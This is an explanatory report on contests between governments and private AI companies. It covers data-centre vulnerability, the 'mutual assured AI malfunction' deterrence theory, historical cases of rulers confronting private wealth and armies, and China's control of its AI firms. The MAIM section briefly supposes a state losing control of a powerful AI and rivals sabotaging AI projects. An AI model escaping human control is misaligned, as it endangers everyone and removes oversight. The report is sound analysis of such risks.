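No planned law would let American companies defend themselves against ballistic missiles, so they would still need the armed forces. But military protection has limits. By August, Iran and its allies had damaged or destroyed structures at 26 military bases and other sites with US equipment, according to an Associated Press count cited in Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026).

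Soliman thinks a data centre's size and use determine whether a state should defend it like a hospital, which relies on national air defences, or like a military base, which may have its own. A 50-megawatt site might serve local businesses, while a 5-gigawatt one might train a country's most important models. A government that decides which sites get their own defences gains influence over where companies build. But it would find it harder to threaten to leave a site undefended, because an attack there would also hurt its own citizens.

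### How far on-site power helps

Most large data centres have diesel generators, commonly with fuel for a day or two. That was enough for the blackout in Spain and Portugal, but it would not last through a long dispute between a company and its government. Some owners now build their own power stations. xAI installed gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis because the local grid could not supply enough electricity in time.

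An owner who generates power on site depends less on the utility but still depends on the state. xAI needed an air-pollution permit from the county to keep running 15 of its turbines. The gas usually arrives through another company's pipeline, and a court can stop the supply, just as it can with electricity. Buyers of large new turbines face a wait of several years. A nuclear reactor can run for about two years between refuellings, which would make its owner much harder to cut off, but it needs a federal licence and strict security.

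A private power station is no safer from attack than the building next to it. It protects the owner best against accidents and shortages elsewhere on the grid. Several sites far apart are more useful against a hostile government or a foreign army, because customers can move their work between them. But they cost more to build and connect, and if they are all in one country, the same government has authority over all of them.

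### When the state is a tenant

Governments keep much of their own work in private data centres. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In October 2025 a software fault in AWS's northern Virginia region disrupted services around the world for about 15 hours, and Britain's tax authority was among the organisations affected. A government that cut off the power to such a region to punish its owner could shut down its own offices.

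How much a government would harm itself by acting against an AI owner depends on how precisely it can target that owner. The June 2026 order to Anthropic stopped two models without affecting other customers of the same data centres. Fines, frozen bank accounts and the arrest of an executive also leave the machines running. A government therefore rarely needs to attack the infrastructure to hurt the owner, and it has good reason not to. The risk to its own systems is greater when officials act in a hurry or do not know where those systems run.

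A state can avoid this dependence by owning its data centres, but then it has to protect them itself. In September 2025 a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon stopped more than 600 public systems. It also destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, which the government, like the AWS customers in Bahrain, had stored in only one place.

Ukraine did the opposite. A week before Russia invaded in February 2022, its parliament changed the law to let public bodies store their data in clouds abroad, and Amazon helped copy more than 10 petabytes. Russian missiles could no longer destroy those records by hitting a building in Kyiv. But Ukraine came to depend on foreign companies and the governments that regulate them. A country has to weigh the risk of an attack on its data centers against the risk that a foreign supplier refuses service.

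### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the fragility of data centres could help keep the peace between states, an idea they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

One argument starts from the fear that a state with far more capable AI than anyone else could dominate its rivals, or could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore want to stop such a project before it succeeded, and they probably could, because AI projects are vulnerable to cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, to physical attacks on data centres. A government that knows this should not start the project, or should keep it within limits its rivals can accept.

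The name MAIM copies mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because the other could still destroy it in return. But nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of sabotaging a forbidden project so that it fails. The sabotage has to happen before the project succeeds, so a country needs good intelligence about what its rival is building.

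Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks on other countries' data centres. They suggest ways to make that situation more stable, such as building data centres away from cities and agreeing on which projects are unacceptable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats threats of sabotage as a possible default if sabotage is easy, because states could use it even if nobody had planned such a system.

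*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes two main criticisms of deterrence. The first is that it works only if leaders already believe in it, and a leader who does not take the threat seriously may go ahead with an AI project anyway. The second is that deterrence is likely to be temporary, because chips and algorithms keep improving. If these improvements let a small site do the work of a large one, rivals will find such a project harder to detect and stop.

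It is also difficult to decide when to act, because a commercial training run and a bid for military dominance may use the same chips in the same building. A government may act too late if it waits for proof, but may start a war over a commercial product if it acts on suspicion. A defender of MAIM could reply that states don't need certainty to be cautious, since the largest data centres are visible from space and companies with thousands of employees find it hard to keep a secret. That reply is fairly good for new construction, but weaker when a company changes how it uses chips it already has.

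*Against racing to AGI* does not reject deterrence altogether. It accepts that an unrestrained race would also make war more likely, and that a slower race would leave more time for AI safety research. MAIM may therefore be better than a race without it, even if it is dangerous.

The Gulf strikes are only a partial test, because Iran attacked during a war, in retaliation for air strikes, and was not trying to stop a particular AI project. But the UAE's response points to a weakness in using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. If governments react by spreading data centres out, burying them and surrounding them with interceptors, sabotage becomes harder and the threat of it deters less. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with missile defences, and limited them by treaty in 1972. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites that treaty as an example of the effort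 needed to keep nuclear deterrence stable.

MAIM is a theory about states, but private companies own most of the data centres at risk. A company could not lawfully strike back at a foreign government that sabotaged its training run, so it would depend on its own government for warnings, protection and diplomacy. That government would also need to know what the company was training before it could promise rivals that nothing dangerous was under way. If rivals seriously threatened sabotage, a government that had left AI companies alone would have a strong reason to start inspecting them, and perhaps to stop some of their projects.

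## What does history show about private power facing rulers?

Rulers have usually beaten rich people who had no soldiers, although winning could take years and the rulers did not always get the money. Private owners who commanded armies did better, but mainly where the state was weak or far away. Nine well-known cases from 1307 to 2023 show how such contests went, including one in which a government took control of a new technology, nuclear energy.

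### How rulers came to control force

The sociologist Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compared early European governments to protection rackets. A racketeer threatens people and then charges them for safety. Kings often did much the same when they taxed their subjects for protection in wars the kings themselves had started.

Tilly used the comparison to explain how strong states arose without anyone planning them. A ruler at war needed money, so he taxed his subjects and borrowed from people with capital, meaning wealth they could lend or invest. He needed officials to collect the taxes, and borrowing gave him a reason to help his lenders grow richer.

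Tilly uses invented numbers to illustrate the economic historian Frederic Lane's analysis of who profits from protection. A prince collects 75 million pounds in taxes and spends 50 million on holding off enemies and keeping order, so he keeps 25 million. One of his merchants pays 10 pounds of that tax, while the merchant's foreign competitors each pay their own princes 15 pounds for the same protection. The merchant therefore has a 5-pound advantage over them, even though his prince charges him more than the protection costs. This helps explain why rich people and rulers have cooperated more often than they have fought.

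At first kings shared the use of force with their nobles. No king could fight a war without lords who brought their own men, and the lords could turn those men against him. The Tudors in England and Cardinal Richelieu in France therefore broke up private armies and pulled down castles. By the later eighteenth century most European monarchs had permanent armies much stronger than any other armed group at home. They still could not govern by force alone, so they relied on local landowners and secured their loyalty with tax exemptions and honours.

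In a later book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Tilly added that the balance between force and money varied from state to state. Where merchants and bankers were rich, as in Venice and the Dutch Republic, rulers had to bargain with them. In Russia, where money was scarce, rulers took resources from landowners and peasants by force. England and France had plenty of both soldiers and capital, and eventually built stronger armies than states that had only one.

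Tilly was mainly concerned with violence inside a state's borders. *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (Thomson 1994) studied private violence abroad and found that governments tolerated it for much longer. For about six centuries before 1900, people bought and sold soldiers much like other goods. Governments licensed privateers (private ships that attacked enemy trade) and let trading companies make war.

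Thomson distinguishes owning the means of force from having the right to decide how to use them. A privateer owned his ship, but the state decided whom he could attack. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over a similar division in 2026. Anthropic owned Claude, and the Pentagon wanted sole authority over how the military used it.

In Thomson's account, governments ended private violence mainly because it caused trouble with other governments, rather than because their own citizens demanded it. Other governments held a state responsible when its subjects attacked them. European powers abolished privateering by an international agreement, while the United States and then other countries passed laws against serving in foreign armies. If she is right, pressure from foreign governments may do more than domestic politics to bring AI companies under state control. A rival state's threat to sabotage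 a data centre would be an example of such pressure.

### Wealth without soldiers

The Knights Templar were a religious order of soldiers, founded in 1119 to protect Christian pilgrims in the Holy Land. By the thirteenth century they also ran large banks in Paris and London and owned estates across Europe. Most of their soldiers were in the East, too far away to defend this wealth. Barber, in *The Knights Templars*, puts the membership at about 7,000 in the late thirteenth century, more than two-thirds of whom never went to the East. Most of the members in Europe were administrators, craftsmen and farm workers, and most were either teenagers or middle-aged.

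Philip IV of France relied on the Templars' bankers. The order's treasurers in Paris were almost royal officials, and one was auditing the king's accounts in Rouen when Philip's men arrested him. Philip had told them to arrest every Templar in France on 13 October 1307, on charges of heresy, and to seize the order's property. He was short of money and had seized the property of France's Jews the year before. He also knew that he could manage without the Templars' bank, because he had set up his own treasury at the Louvre in 1295, although he later returned some of the work to the order.

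The Templars' best protection was the pope, who alone had authority over them. Barber, in *The Trial of the Templars*, describes how Clement V suspended the proceedings early in 1308 and restarted them only after months of pressure from Philip, including an implied threat of violence. By May 1310 almost 600 Templars had agreed to defend the order. An archbishop the king had nominated then condemned 54 of them, and royal officials burned them in a field outside Paris. The pope dissolved the order in March 1312 but gave its property to the Hospitallers, another military order. Philip had destroyed the Templars in about four and a half years without getting their lands, though he made the Hospitallers pay him a huge sum for the trial's cost.

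Historians disagree about his motives. Barber thinks Philip wanted money but may also have sincerely believed the charges. *A Heresy of State* (Théry 2013) connects the trial with the growth of the French monarchy, which was claiming the popes' religious authority for itself. If Théry is right, the order's usefulness as a bank could hardly have saved it, because Philip wanted religious authority, which the Templars could not provide.

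Jakob Fugger, a German banker from Augsburg, fared much better. In 1519 he lent King Charles of Spain money to bribe the seven German princes who would elect the next Holy Roman Emperor. Charles's main rival was Francis I of France. *Charles V, money problems, and the Fugger family* puts the loan at more than 600,000 ducats, while many historians give about 544,000 florins. At roughly 1.4 florins to the ducat, the higher figure is close to the cost of the whole election, so it may include loans from other bankers.

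Charles won but was slow to repay. On 24 April 1523 (date from Burkhardt, *24. April 1523*, 2007), Fugger reminded the emperor by letter that he "could not have gained the Roman Crown save with mine aid". Fugger added that he would have made more money by supporting France. He also demanded his money, with interest, "without further delay", according to *The Life and Times of Jacob Fugger* (Financial History, 2015).

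Charles V, the most powerful man in Europe, did not punish Fugger. He repaid the election loan by giving the Fugger firm revenues from mines and from three Spanish orders of knights, according to the encyclopedia entry *Jakob Fugger*. When critics accused Fugger of monopolising the metal trade, Charles issued two decrees in 1525 that protected him. Fugger had no soldiers, but Charles expected to need more loans, and Fugger could lend to his enemies instead.

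The Fuggers fared worse in later years. Spain suspended payments to its lenders in 1557, and over the following decades Genoese bankers largely replaced German ones. *The decline of the Fugger in the seventeenth century* (Alloza Aparicio, Fernández Izquierdo and colleagues) finds that the Spanish crown still favoured the Fuggers, exempting them from its payment suspensions of 1607 and 1627. But in 1626 it made the unwilling firm cover the royal household's expenses, at 50,000 ducats a month. In 1630 it stopped paying for the mercury that the Fuggers mined, because it wanted the silver for a war in Italy.

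By 1632 the Fugger firm could not pay its creditors, and the Spanish crown owed it between two and three million ducats. King Philip IV protected the firm from lawsuits but complained that its managers had made it a burden. Alloza Aparicio and colleagues write that he "first strangled his bankers and then blamed them for inefficiency". The crown never confiscated the firm, but the Fuggers might have lost less if the crown had not depended on them so heavily.

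J. P. Morgan, the leading American banker of his day, had great power over the US government for about three weeks. In October 1907 depositors rushed to withdraw their money from New York's trust companies, which were lightly regulated banks. The United States had no central bank to lend to them. The Treasury deposited about $25 million in New York banks, but it lacked both the staff and the legal powers to organise a rescue. Morgan's assistants examined the trust companies' books, and he decided which to save. One night he locked the trust companies' presidents in his library until they agreed to contribute to a loan.

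Morgan also won a concession for US Steel, a company he had helped to create. A large stockbroker was close to failing, and it had used shares in a competitor of US Steel, the Tennessee Coal, Iron and Railroad Company, as collateral for much of its borrowing. Morgan proposed that US Steel buy the competitor. The purchase might have broken antitrust laws, so two of US Steel's leaders travelled to Washington overnight and saw President Theodore Roosevelt on 4 November, before the stock market opened. Roosevelt, who had little time to find out whether the purchase was necessary, told them he would not object.

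After the panic, Congress looked for a way to do without Morgan. It created a commission on banking in 1908 and the Federal Reserve, a central bank, in December 1913, nine months after Morgan died. The next president, William Howard Taft, sued to break up US Steel in 1911, partly because of the purchase, but the company won in the Supreme Court in 1920 and kept the competitor it had bought. Morgan also kept his fortune, but the government had made sure it would not need to ask a private banker for help in the next panic.

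Mikhail Khodorkovsky also owed his position to a government short of money. In 1995 Russia borrowed from a few private bankers and pledged shares in state companies as security. It did not repay them, and Khodorkovsky's bank gained control of the oil company Yukos for roughly $300 million. By 2003 Yukos produced about a fifth of Russia's oil, and he was the richest man in the country. He financed opposition parties and, at a televised meeting in February 2003, complained to President Vladimir Putin about corruption in a deal involving a state oil company.

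By then oil prices had recovered, and Putin did not need the bankers' loans. The authorities arrested one of Khodorkovsky's partners in July. On 25 October armed agents boarded Khodorkovsky's plane in Siberia and arrested him too. Tax officials then demanded billions of dollars from Yukos, and in December 2004 the government auctioned its main production unit. The state oil company Rosneft took over the buyer, an unknown company, within days. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison. In 2014 an international tribunal awarded the main shareholders of Yukos $50 billion, which Russia has refused to pay.

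Yukos's oil kept flowing under its new owner because the wells and most of the workers stayed. A seized frontier AI company would be less certain to keep its value, because its best engineers could leave.

### Private armies

In fifteenth-century Italy, cities hired armies under contract from captains called condottieri, who recruited the soldiers. When the duke of Milan died in 1447 without a legitimate son, the citizens declared a republic and hired one of the best captains, Francesco Sforza, to defend them against Venice. He defeated the Venetians in September 1448, made a deal with them a month later and turned his army against Milan.

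The republic had few good troops of its own and could not replace Sforza's in time. He blockaded the city for months, and its people began to starve. In February 1450 a crowd overthrew the republic's leaders, and the city soon accepted Sforza as duke. His marriage to the old duke's daughter also helped him, as did money from Cosimo de' Medici, the banker who dominated Florence. Sforza's family ruled Milan until the French drove them out in 1499, and returned to power for short periods after that.

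Albrecht von Wallenstein, a Bohemian nobleman, had a far larger army than Sforza and lost it in about a month. Emperor Ferdinand II could not afford to raise enough troops for the Thirty Years' War, so in 1625 Wallenstein raised an army for him with his own money and credit. He then maintained it by making occupied towns and provinces hand over cash and supplies. In 1630 the German princes, who feared and resented him, persuaded Ferdinand to dismiss him. Swedish victories forced the emperor to call him back within two years.

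Wallenstein then began to negotiate with the enemy on his own account, and Ferdinand suspected treason. In January 1634 Wallenstein had his senior officers sign a declaration of loyalty to him. Less than two weeks later Ferdinand secretly released them from their duty to obey Wallenstein. Most of the generals chose the emperor, who could confirm their ranks and reward them with land. Wallenstein fled towards the Swedes with a small force, and on 25 February officers from his own army killed him in the town of Eger. Ferdinand divided much of Wallenstein's property among the men who had helped. The emperor's son took over the army and, with Spanish help, beat the Swedes that September.

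The English East India Company kept its power for a century because it was thousands of miles from the government that had authorised it. In 1757 its small army defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, after the company had secretly promised his throne to one of his commanders. Eight years later the Mughal emperor, who by then had little real power, gave the company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. It used the taxes to pay for more soldiers, most of them Indian, and by the early nineteenth century it had more than 200,000.

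Parliament took 92 years to bring the company under control. Thomson traces the process from 1766, when the House of Commons began an inquiry into the company's activities in India. The company claimed that its territories were its property. A law the next year let the company keep them but made it pay the government £400,000 a year. By 1773 it could not pay and had to borrow £1.4 million from the government. The government also told the company that its privileges could not outweigh "the good of the community".

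In 1784 Parliament put the East India Company's civil and military decisions under a Board of Control, with six members appointed by the king. The company still governed India, but the board approved its orders. Parliament claimed formal sovereignty over the territories in 1813 and ended the company's trade in 1833. After much of the Bengal army rebelled in 1857, the Crown took over the government of India in 1858.

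The company could resist for so long partly because Parliament and the king were competing for control of its money, and because it bribed members of Parliament, though Thomson is unsure how much the bribes mattered. The company also had a good bargaining position while a letter from London took about six months to reach Calcutta. But it depended on British warships and sometimes British troops, and after 1773 on British loans.

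The directors of the Dutch East India Company had a better way of avoiding control, because many of them were also members of the government. Thomson quotes a 1622 pamphlet's complaint that unhappy shareholders found the directors sitting in every office to which they could appeal. Critics of the AI industry now call a similar arrangement fusion. The Hudson's Bay Company, which governed a large part of what is now Canada, agreed in 1869 to give up its political power for £300,000 and a share of the land. It then carried on as an ordinary business until it collapsed in 2025.

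Thomson wrote in 1994 that it was hard to imagine a government again letting a company hire its own army. Russia later did almost exactly that with the Wagner Group, led by Yevgeny Prigozhin. Wagner fought in Syria, Africa and Ukraine, where it sent tens of thousands of recruits from Russian prisons into battle. Putin later said the state had paid about $1 billion for its fighters' wages and bonuses in one year. The idea has American supporters too. Compact's *Neoliberalism Comes for the Warfare State* reports that Erik Prince, who founded the military contractor Blackwater, offered the White House a $25 billion plan for mass deportations with privately run camps.

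Prigozhin lost his usefulness to Putin as the regular army recovered. Russia had called up 300,000 reservists in the autumn of 2022, and Wagner finished its main task, the capture of the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut, in May 2023. In June the defence ministry told all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's control of Wagner. He refused, and on 23 June he launched a mutiny. By the next morning his men had occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don. A column drove to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow, shooting down several military aircraft on the way.

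Few Russian units tried to stop Wagner, but almost none joined it. Prigozhin turned back that evening after the president of Belarus arranged a deal. He died in a plane crash two months after the mutiny began. The Kremlin denied killing him, and the defence ministry took over most of Wagner's operations. Wagner had shown that a nuclear-armed state could be poorly guarded for a day, but Prigozhin would have had no way to govern Moscow if he had reached it.

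### A technology the state already owned

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the best-known example of complete state control over a new technology. Congress argued for about ten months, mostly over whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge, before President Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. The Act gave the government ownership of all uranium and plutonium usable in reactors or bombs, and of nearly all the plants that produced them. It banned private patents on nuclear weapons and created a category of secret information that included even discoveries made in private laboratories. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over at the start of 1947.

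Private companies had very little to lose, because the government had paid about $2 billion to develop the bomb during the war and already owned the factories. Companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide had built and run the factories under contract. The government still needed their engineers, so it kept hiring contractors to operate the factories, but they could not sell the product to anyone else.

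The government's monopoly also proved temporary for everything except weapons. Officials wanted nuclear power stations and thought private firms would build them faster. A new law let companies own reactors under licence from 1954, and another let them own nuclear fuel from 1964. The government wanted private investment within eight years of creating the monopoly, even though it had secrecy, ownership and public fear of the bomb on its side.

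The Act is a poor precedent for a government that wants to take over AI, because Congress in 1946 was deciding what to do with public property. Under a similar law on frontier AI, the government would have to take models and data centres from private owners and pay them the compensation that the US Constitution requires.

### What the cases have in common

The length of each contest in the table runs from the first open move to the result.

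| Private party | What it held | What the ruler needed | Who controlled armed men | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templars, 1307 | Banks and estates | Money and financial services | The king | 4½ years | The pope dissolved the order |
| Fugger, 1519 | Ready money and mines | Loans | The emperor, if he could pay them | No open contest | Charles protected him, but the firm was insolvent by 1632 |
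| Morgan, 1907 | Money and other bankers' trust | An end to the panic | The government | 3 weeks | Morgan won a concession, then Congress created a central bank |
| Khodorkovsky, 2003 | An oil company | Oil and taxes | The state | 17 months | He went to prison and lost the company |
| Sforza, 1450 | A hired army | Defence against Venice | Sforza | 16 months | He became duke |
| Wallenstein, 1634 | An army and credit | Troops | Wallenstein, until his officers left him | 1 month | His own officers killed him |
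| East India Company, 1757–1858 | An army and Indian taxes | Revenue and rule at a distance | The company, with British support | 92 years | The Crown took over |
| Prigozhin, 2023 | Tens of thousands of fighters | Assault troops | Both sides | 1 day | He gave up and died two months later |
| Nuclear contractors, 1946 | Skilled staff | People to run the plants | The government | 10 months | The state kept ownership, then relaxed it |

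Lenders were protected only while the ruler expected to need them again. Charles V wanted Fugger's next loan more than he wanted to avoid repaying the last one, but Philip IV of France could gain more by seizing the Templars' property at once than by continuing to use their bank. Lenders were also safer if their wealth was hard to seize. About two-thirds of the Templars' houses were in lands that Philip controlled, while Fugger had money and agents in many countries. An AI company has both kinds of wealth. The police can find its data centres as easily as a Templar estate, but they cannot seize a model that the company has not yet trained.

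Rulers could slowly exploit even the private firms they depended on. The Spanish crown needed the Fuggers, so it kept them in business and kept making them lend. A government could similarly demand more work from an AI supplier at lower prices without threatening to seize the company.

Rulers often acted against a private owner once they had a substitute, which made acting easier, but they usually also had a political reason. Putin had Rosneft and a budget surplus, and Khodorkovsky was supporting the opposition. Ferdinand had other generals, and Wallenstein was talking with the enemy. The Russian army had new soldiers to replace Wagner's. A substitute alone was not enough reason to attack. Spain could borrow from the Genoese for decades without seizing the Fuggers, since a banker it no longer depended on was no danger to it. Britain had supervised the government of India through its own board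 since 1784, yet it removed the East India Company only after the rebellion of 1857.

The cases with private armies fit the idea that armed companies win where states are weak or distant. Sforza faced a republic only a few years old, and the East India Company faced a declining empire. Thomson's book adds William Walker, an American adventurer who ruled Nicaragua for eighteen months with a private force. Wallenstein and Prigozhin each challenged the ruler who had authorised their troops and helped to pay them, and their men could choose to obey that ruler instead.

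Tilly's essay helps explain the difference. He uses the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's idea that an authority is legitimate if other powerful people are likely to back its decisions. Ferdinand's order against Wallenstein had no force until the generals accepted it. Nobody outside Milan would back its republic against Sforza. On this view, a government in a dispute with an AI company should care a good deal about what judges, cloud providers and other AI companies will do, because an order alone may not be enough.

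None of the rich men without soldiers won an open fight against a ruler determined to break him. Fugger and Morgan got what they wanted by being useful in an emergency, when the ruler had no time to look for anyone else. Their position is probably the closest historical parallel to the power of an AI company today. The company would be most powerful in a crisis in which officials needed its model within days, but they would have good reason to find another supplier afterwards.

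### Testing the method

Famous cases are a biased sample. People remember the Templars because a king burned them, and Khodorkovsky and China's Jack Ma because they were so powerful before they fell. Hardly anyone writes about a banker who quietly got a tax exemption and died rich. The sample probably contains too many violent endings, so it may make rulers look more aggressive than they usually were.

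Less famous lenders provide a rough check. Edward I of England expelled the country's Jews in 1290, after decades of heavy royal taxes had left them with little to lend. Parliament granted him a very large tax at the time, and he was already borrowing from the Riccardi, bankers from the Italian city of Lucca. When they could not lend him enough for a war with France in 1294, he seized their assets too. *Charles V, money problems, and the Fugger family* mentions the Bardi and Peruzzi of Florence, who lost fortunes in the fourteenth century largely because rulers such as Edward III did not repay them.

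These examples support the claim that lenders were safe only while they could still lend. They also suggest that Fugger was unusually lucky. But we can't use these nine cases to estimate how often lenders got into trouble, because they are cases that somebody thought worth recording. A fairer test would list every bank that lent to the English crown over, say, 150 years and count how many the king ruined, how many failed for other reasons and how many prospered.

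Who seems to have won also depends on when we judge the outcome. The East India Company was winning in 1765 but had lost by 1858. Wallenstein looked indispensable in 1632 but was assassinated in 1634. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon is less than a year old, so a historian writing in 2040 might name a different winner than we would now.

The cases are also not independent of one another. Putin was the ruler in two of them and may have learned from the first how to handle the second. Thomson acknowledges a similar problem in her own research. She treats the end of private violence as a single case, which she says rules out a truly comparative study. Tilly wrote that his essay offered "no evidence worthy of the name" and warned against reading the future of one group of countries from the past of another. Both works show how a ruler can come to control private power, but they are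 weaker grounds for predicting that one will.

Hindsight also makes it too easy to find a substitute. Ferdinand's son looks like an adequate replacement for Wallenstein because he won a battle seven months later. If he had lost it, we might cite the same case as an example of a ruler who acted too early. To avoid this mistake, we would have to judge substitutes by what the ruler knew when he decided.

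### How AI differs

Contests over AI can move much faster than most of these cases. Parliament needed decades to learn what the East India Company was doing and to build an administration that could replace it, while the US government stopped two of Anthropic's models within hours in June 2026. But speed does not always help the state. Leading AI companies can be only months apart, so a government that spent four and a half years in court, as long as Philip spent on the Templars, would end up with an obsolete model.

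Private ownership of the leading technology is also unusual. The top AI companies have models that no government has built for itself. By contrast, the Templars' castles and Wallenstein's guns were not much better than their rulers', and the US government owned the nuclear plants from the start. Sforza may be the nearest parallel, since he controlled the best army available to Milan, but he could use it against the city directly. An AI company can refuse to work, and it could use a strong model for much else, but it cannot lawfully use force.

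The greatest difference between these cases and a conflict involving AI may be how many people each side needs. Wallenstein fell because his officers deserted him, and Prigozhin could not go far without soldiers from other units. Philip IV needed hundreds of officials to arrest the Templars in one morning. Until now, both rulers and private owners have had to persuade other people to act for them, and those people could change sides. If AI systems did the work of the officers and officials, we could learn much less from these cases about who would win.

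## Does the answer differ outside the United States?

China's government can stop a private AI company faster than the US government can, and the owner has no independent court to appeal to. In the Gulf monarchies, the ruling families control both the state and the largest AI investors, so the two sides often have the same leaders. Most other countries have no frontier AI company and must deal with foreign owners who answer first to the US or Chinese government.

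### How China steers its companies

China's leading AI developers, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, are private, but officials control much of what these companies need. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering". A company must register a chatbot with the internet regulator before offering it to the public. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company tests the model on at least 500 questions it should not answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.

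China's Communist Party has committees inside most large companies, and the state sometimes buys a small stake with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. Sam Altman's plan to give the American public 5% of each leading AI company would bring less control than that 1% stake.

Beijing also influences who gets computing power. State bodies build large data centres, rent out capacity and decide which chips publicly funded sites may use. With so many tools, the government rarely needs to seize a company. The Cairo Review predicts that it would seize one only if its other tools failed or the company became both essential and unmanageable, for example by refusing military work.

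Nobody outside China knows what would happen if a Chinese developer refused such work, as Anthropic did. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved with China's military, although a US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping it.

### Ant Group and Jack Ma

In late October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, gave a speech in Shanghai accusing China's banks of thinking like pawnshops and its regulators of holding back innovation. He controlled Ant Group, a payments and lending company that was about to sell at least $34 billion of shares, which would have been the largest offering in history at the time. Regulators summoned him on 2 November. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale.

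The regulators had a genuine financial concern. Ant arranged consumer loans but supplied only about 2% of the money itself, so banks would bear most of the losses if borrowers did not repay. Draft rules published on the day of Ma's summons would have made lenders like Ant supply at least 30%. But Ant had been lending this way for years, and regulators had approved the share sale, so the speech probably affected the timing.

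Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market position. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, reducing his share of the votes from more than 50% to about 6%. That summer Ant bought back some of its shares at a price that valued the company at $79 billion, about a quarter of its value before the cancelled share sale.

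Unlike Khodorkovsky, Ma stayed out of prison and kept a large fortune. In February 2025 he sat in the front row when President Xi Jinping met business leaders to encourage private investment. Xi's government had shown it could break an owner's power without destroying his companies, and it later wanted those companies' help with AI.

### Blocked deals and travel limits

China has since used similar pressure on an AI company that had moved abroad. Manus, which makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), had Chinese founders but was based in Singapore. Meta bought it in late December 2025 for around $2 billion, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). Chinese officials began reviewing the sale in January. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026) reported that in March they barred two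 of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country. On 27 April the officials ordered the companies to undo the deal.

Gordon (2026) pointed out in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that it was unclear how Meta could unwind the deal. A buyer can return shares, but its engineers will still know what they have learned. Meta cut Manus staff off from its internal data at the start of June (The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026)). Some of Manus's early investors, including the Chinese company Tencent, then planned to buy it back for $2 billion, and Manus considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China (The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026)). By August, Manus was preparing to operate independently again (CNA's *AI firm Manus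 to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026)).

Neither company had its headquarters in China, but Beijing could keep the founders from leaving. Meta also stood to lose revenue from advertisers based in China, which came to about $18 billion in 2024.

Beijing now limits travel by AI staff who have not tried to sell anything. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. By September the limits also covered the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news site's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, notes that the limits are not a complete travel ban and may not apply to every restricted person's family. The reports rely on anonymous sources.

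Chinese border rules that took effect on 15 September give officials a clearer legal basis for some exit bans. Officials can stop citizens who break technology export rules from leaving if the breach endangers industrial or technological security (ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026)). Citizens who harm national security while abroad can face a ban of six months to three years after they return. HRIC (2026), a group that campaigns for human rights in China, objects that officials can impose this second kind of ban without charges or a court hearing. A Taiwanese official thinks the rules legalise what border officers were already doing, according to The Express Tribune's *China's new tech, national security exit rules take effect* (2026). China's internet regulator responded that ordinary travellers have nothing to fear.

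### What control costs China

If the US government seized an AI company, the company's engineers could leave for a foreign competitor. China's travel limits partly prevent this. But officials cannot order an engineer to have good ideas, and the limits may drive away people who are not yet important enough to be restricted. Bloomberg concluded that ambitious specialists might have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary, *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

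Suppose the limits keep 20 senior engineers a year who would otherwise have left, but lead 50 students abroad not to come home (both numbers are invented). The government gains at first, because the senior engineers are more useful today. It may lose ten years later, when the students would have been running laboratories.

Companies can also leave early. Digitimes reports that many Chinese founders now register their companies abroad from the first day, and that start-ups are moving technical staff and data centres to Singapore and the United States. Kam (2026), in *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia’s Regulatory Challenge*, sees the Manus case as a sign of how hard it is to regulate Chinese talent and technology once they are abroad.

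Political control is only one reason to go. Fortune (2026) reports that the United States attracted about 68% of the world's start-up funding in 2025, compared with 12% for all of Asia, and founders from other Asian countries are moving there too. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) found that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one in China had moved the other way. That gap predates the 2026 travel limits, but they could widen it, even as China offers foreign scientists a special visa and generous grants.

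Steering can also slow the research. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips and released the model late.

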